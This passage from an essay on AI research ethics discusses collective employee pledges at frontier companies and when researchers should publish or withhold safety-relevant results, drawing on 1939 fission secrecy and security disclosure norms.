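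Resignations also work better when people act together. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development, but the letter did not commit them to stop work. If each of them had promised to refuse any run that lacked a convincing safety argument, provided that most of the others promised too, their employers could not easily have replaced them. Luegenbiehl and Davis valued codes of ethics for much the same reason.

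### Publishing or withholding results

Scientists normally publish, because other people can't correct a result they haven't seen. An engineer has no general duty to publish, but she must tell people about dangers that affect them. For most results on safety, scientists and engineers have the same duty. If a researcher finds that a popular method of monitoring models fails, she must make that known whether she sees herself as a scientist or an engineer, even if her employer sells the method.

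Researchers disagree about whether to publish results that would help someone do harm. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he asked colleagues not to publish measurements that would help show whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American physicists later kept their measurements of graphite secret, while German physicists wrongly concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, but it did little harm to science, since the physicists published after the war.

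Withholding a result works only if nearly everyone who has it agrees to withhold it. If a machine learning researcher finds a cheap way to give models a dangerous ability, then learns that three other teams have found it too, she should ask whether her silence would delay anyone who meant harm, or only the people who could build a defence.

A researcher can often publish a warning without the details someone would need to cause the harm. Computer security researchers commonly tell a manufacturer about a fault and allow about 90 days for a repair before they release the details. This practice would suit a flaw in one company's safeguards, but it suits a dangerous training method less well because nobody can issue a repair for a method. In that case, she may have to give the details only to people who have a reason to check them.

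A researcher who withholds a result should be honest about why. Companies keep results secret to stay ahead of competitors, and may cite safety because it sounds better. One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether the company would show the result to an outside expert who promised not to use it commercially.

A researcher who doubts the danger should also publish tests in which she found no dangerous ability in a model. She should give enough detail for others to judge how likely each test was to detect the ability if it was there. People who worry about catastrophe need to see such results, and they may be the readers most willing to look for what she missed.
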